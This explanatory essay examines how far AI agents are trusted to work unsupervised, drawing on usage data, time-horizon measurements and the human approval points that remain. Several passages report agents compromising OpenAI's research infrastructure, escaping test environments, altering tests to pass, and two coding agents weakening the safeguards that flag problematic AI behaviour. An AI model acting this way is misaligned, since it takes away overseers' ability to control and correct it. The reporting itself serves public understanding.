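Few customers care who wrote a program, and a developer can often test it in seconds. Software development was by far the largest use of AI agents in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

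Claude Code starts out close to an advisor because its default settings require the user to approve each action. New users turned off all these approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study. The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every action can object before it happens, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to stop it after noticing a problem. The experienced users may also have set harder tasks, and people who disliked delegating may have quit before their 750th session.

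AI companies delegate more of their own work to AI. Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that over 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

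To calculate these shares, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One copy of Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and another graded how much of it was automated. The exact percentage is uncertain because Claude was grading its own role. Grading errors are a less likely explanation for a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, provided the method stayed the same.

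OpenAI's researchers run too many agents to approve each step. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher averages 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. More than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

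At Anthropic, AI systems do most of the checking of other AI agents. One monitor examines actions before an agent carries them out. According to IT之家, it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor often misses it when they do.

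Delegating more work to AI does not necessarily bring equally large gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into production. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* calls the real productivity gain unclear, since more code is not necessarily better software.

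### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

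Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a longer task in place of a stronger opponent.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

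Some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but the latest doublings are above that range.

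OpenAI's figures come from tasks that its own researchers handed to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. They might have learned to avoid requests that agents fail at, or started handing over harder ones, so the improvement could be smaller or larger than the table shows.

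Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate in October by only 11 percentage points. The type of work seems to matter more. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

METR's curve shows what this slow decline means for reliability. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, October's results give an h of about 2.2 hours and a β of about 0.66. The agents would then succeed half the time on 2.2-hour tasks, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The fit is rough because it uses only two data points, but someone who needs a reliable agent clearly has to give it much shorter tasks.

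Naam (2026) bases his argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* on this difference. He extrapolates from benchmark scores and gets an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. He estimates that the real horizons inside OpenAI and Google are 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the differences fall to 33 and 41 times.

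Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what a company can safely hand over, but his ratios probably exaggerate the gap in ability. One reason, which he discusses, is that some of the requests may be impossible. If one request in ten were impossible as written, even a perfect agent would succeed only 90 percent of the time, and a real agent's success rate would drop to 80 percent at much shorter tasks. He also compares an extrapolation with estimates of messy everyday work, and each has its own errors.

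An agent that needs help may still save a person most of a day. In the six months before OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Someone who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour job has delegated nearly all of it, though the job doesn't count as completed unaided.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median respondent would accept losing 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor,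 GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

### Features of agents' work that chess lacks

A chess engine always has the same goal. Someone who asks an agent to make a website faster has not said how much faster, how much to spend, or which features it may remove, so the agent has to guess or ask.

Success can also be hard to measure. Stockfish's developers can play tens of thousands of games to test one small change, but nobody can run a research program that many times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on them. METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff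 considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is narrowing, since METR rated newer models' designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Even in mathematics, checking takes work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of results on October 6, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with formal versions that a computer can verify, but a business plan has no equivalent.

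Agents also work through long chains of steps without seeing everything that matters. A chess engine gets the complete position at each move and can search afresh, so a misjudgment ten moves ago doesn't distort its evaluation of the current position. A coding agent relies on its own notes, files it has already changed and assumptions it made hours earlier. One wrong assumption can spoil every later step, even if the agent carries each one out well.

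A bad chess move affects only the game, while AI agents can send messages, delete files and enter other computers. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later paused part of its training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, agents escaped from test environments.

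An agent may pursue something other than what its user wants. Stockfish can misjudge a position, but it can't switch off the chess clock to win. An agent trained to pass tests, however, may learn to alter them. In October OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior by AI. A reviewer looking for ordinary mistakes could easily miss changes like these, because the agents were altering the system that was supposed to report such behavior.

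Of these features, long chains of steps make it laborious to approve each one, but outside consequences and mistaken aims increase the losses that a reviewer can prevent. Companies often respond by asking for approval less often and at more important moments. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use, so the engineer made one decision instead of hundreds.

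This works well when damage can happen only at the end. It doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files along the way, and the engineer's decision is only as good as the evidence the agent presents, so companies also restrict what an agent can access while it works.

### Where a person still has to decide

Even with better agents, people will stay involved in some decisions for legal reasons or because an organization wants them involved. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Those decisions are infrequent and slow, and mistakes in them are serious, so the effort of approving them is small compared with what is at stake.

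Lawyers can use AI to draft court filings, but they are responsible for what they sign. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. AI may someday write better drafts than any lawyer, but courts will still want someone they can punish for a bad filing.

Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional, rather than software alone, to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. But requiring a person to approve a decision doesn't guarantee that they will give it much thought. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors formally made those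 decisions but left nearly all of the judgment to the system.

European law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. The German credit agency Schufa argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score itself counts as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.
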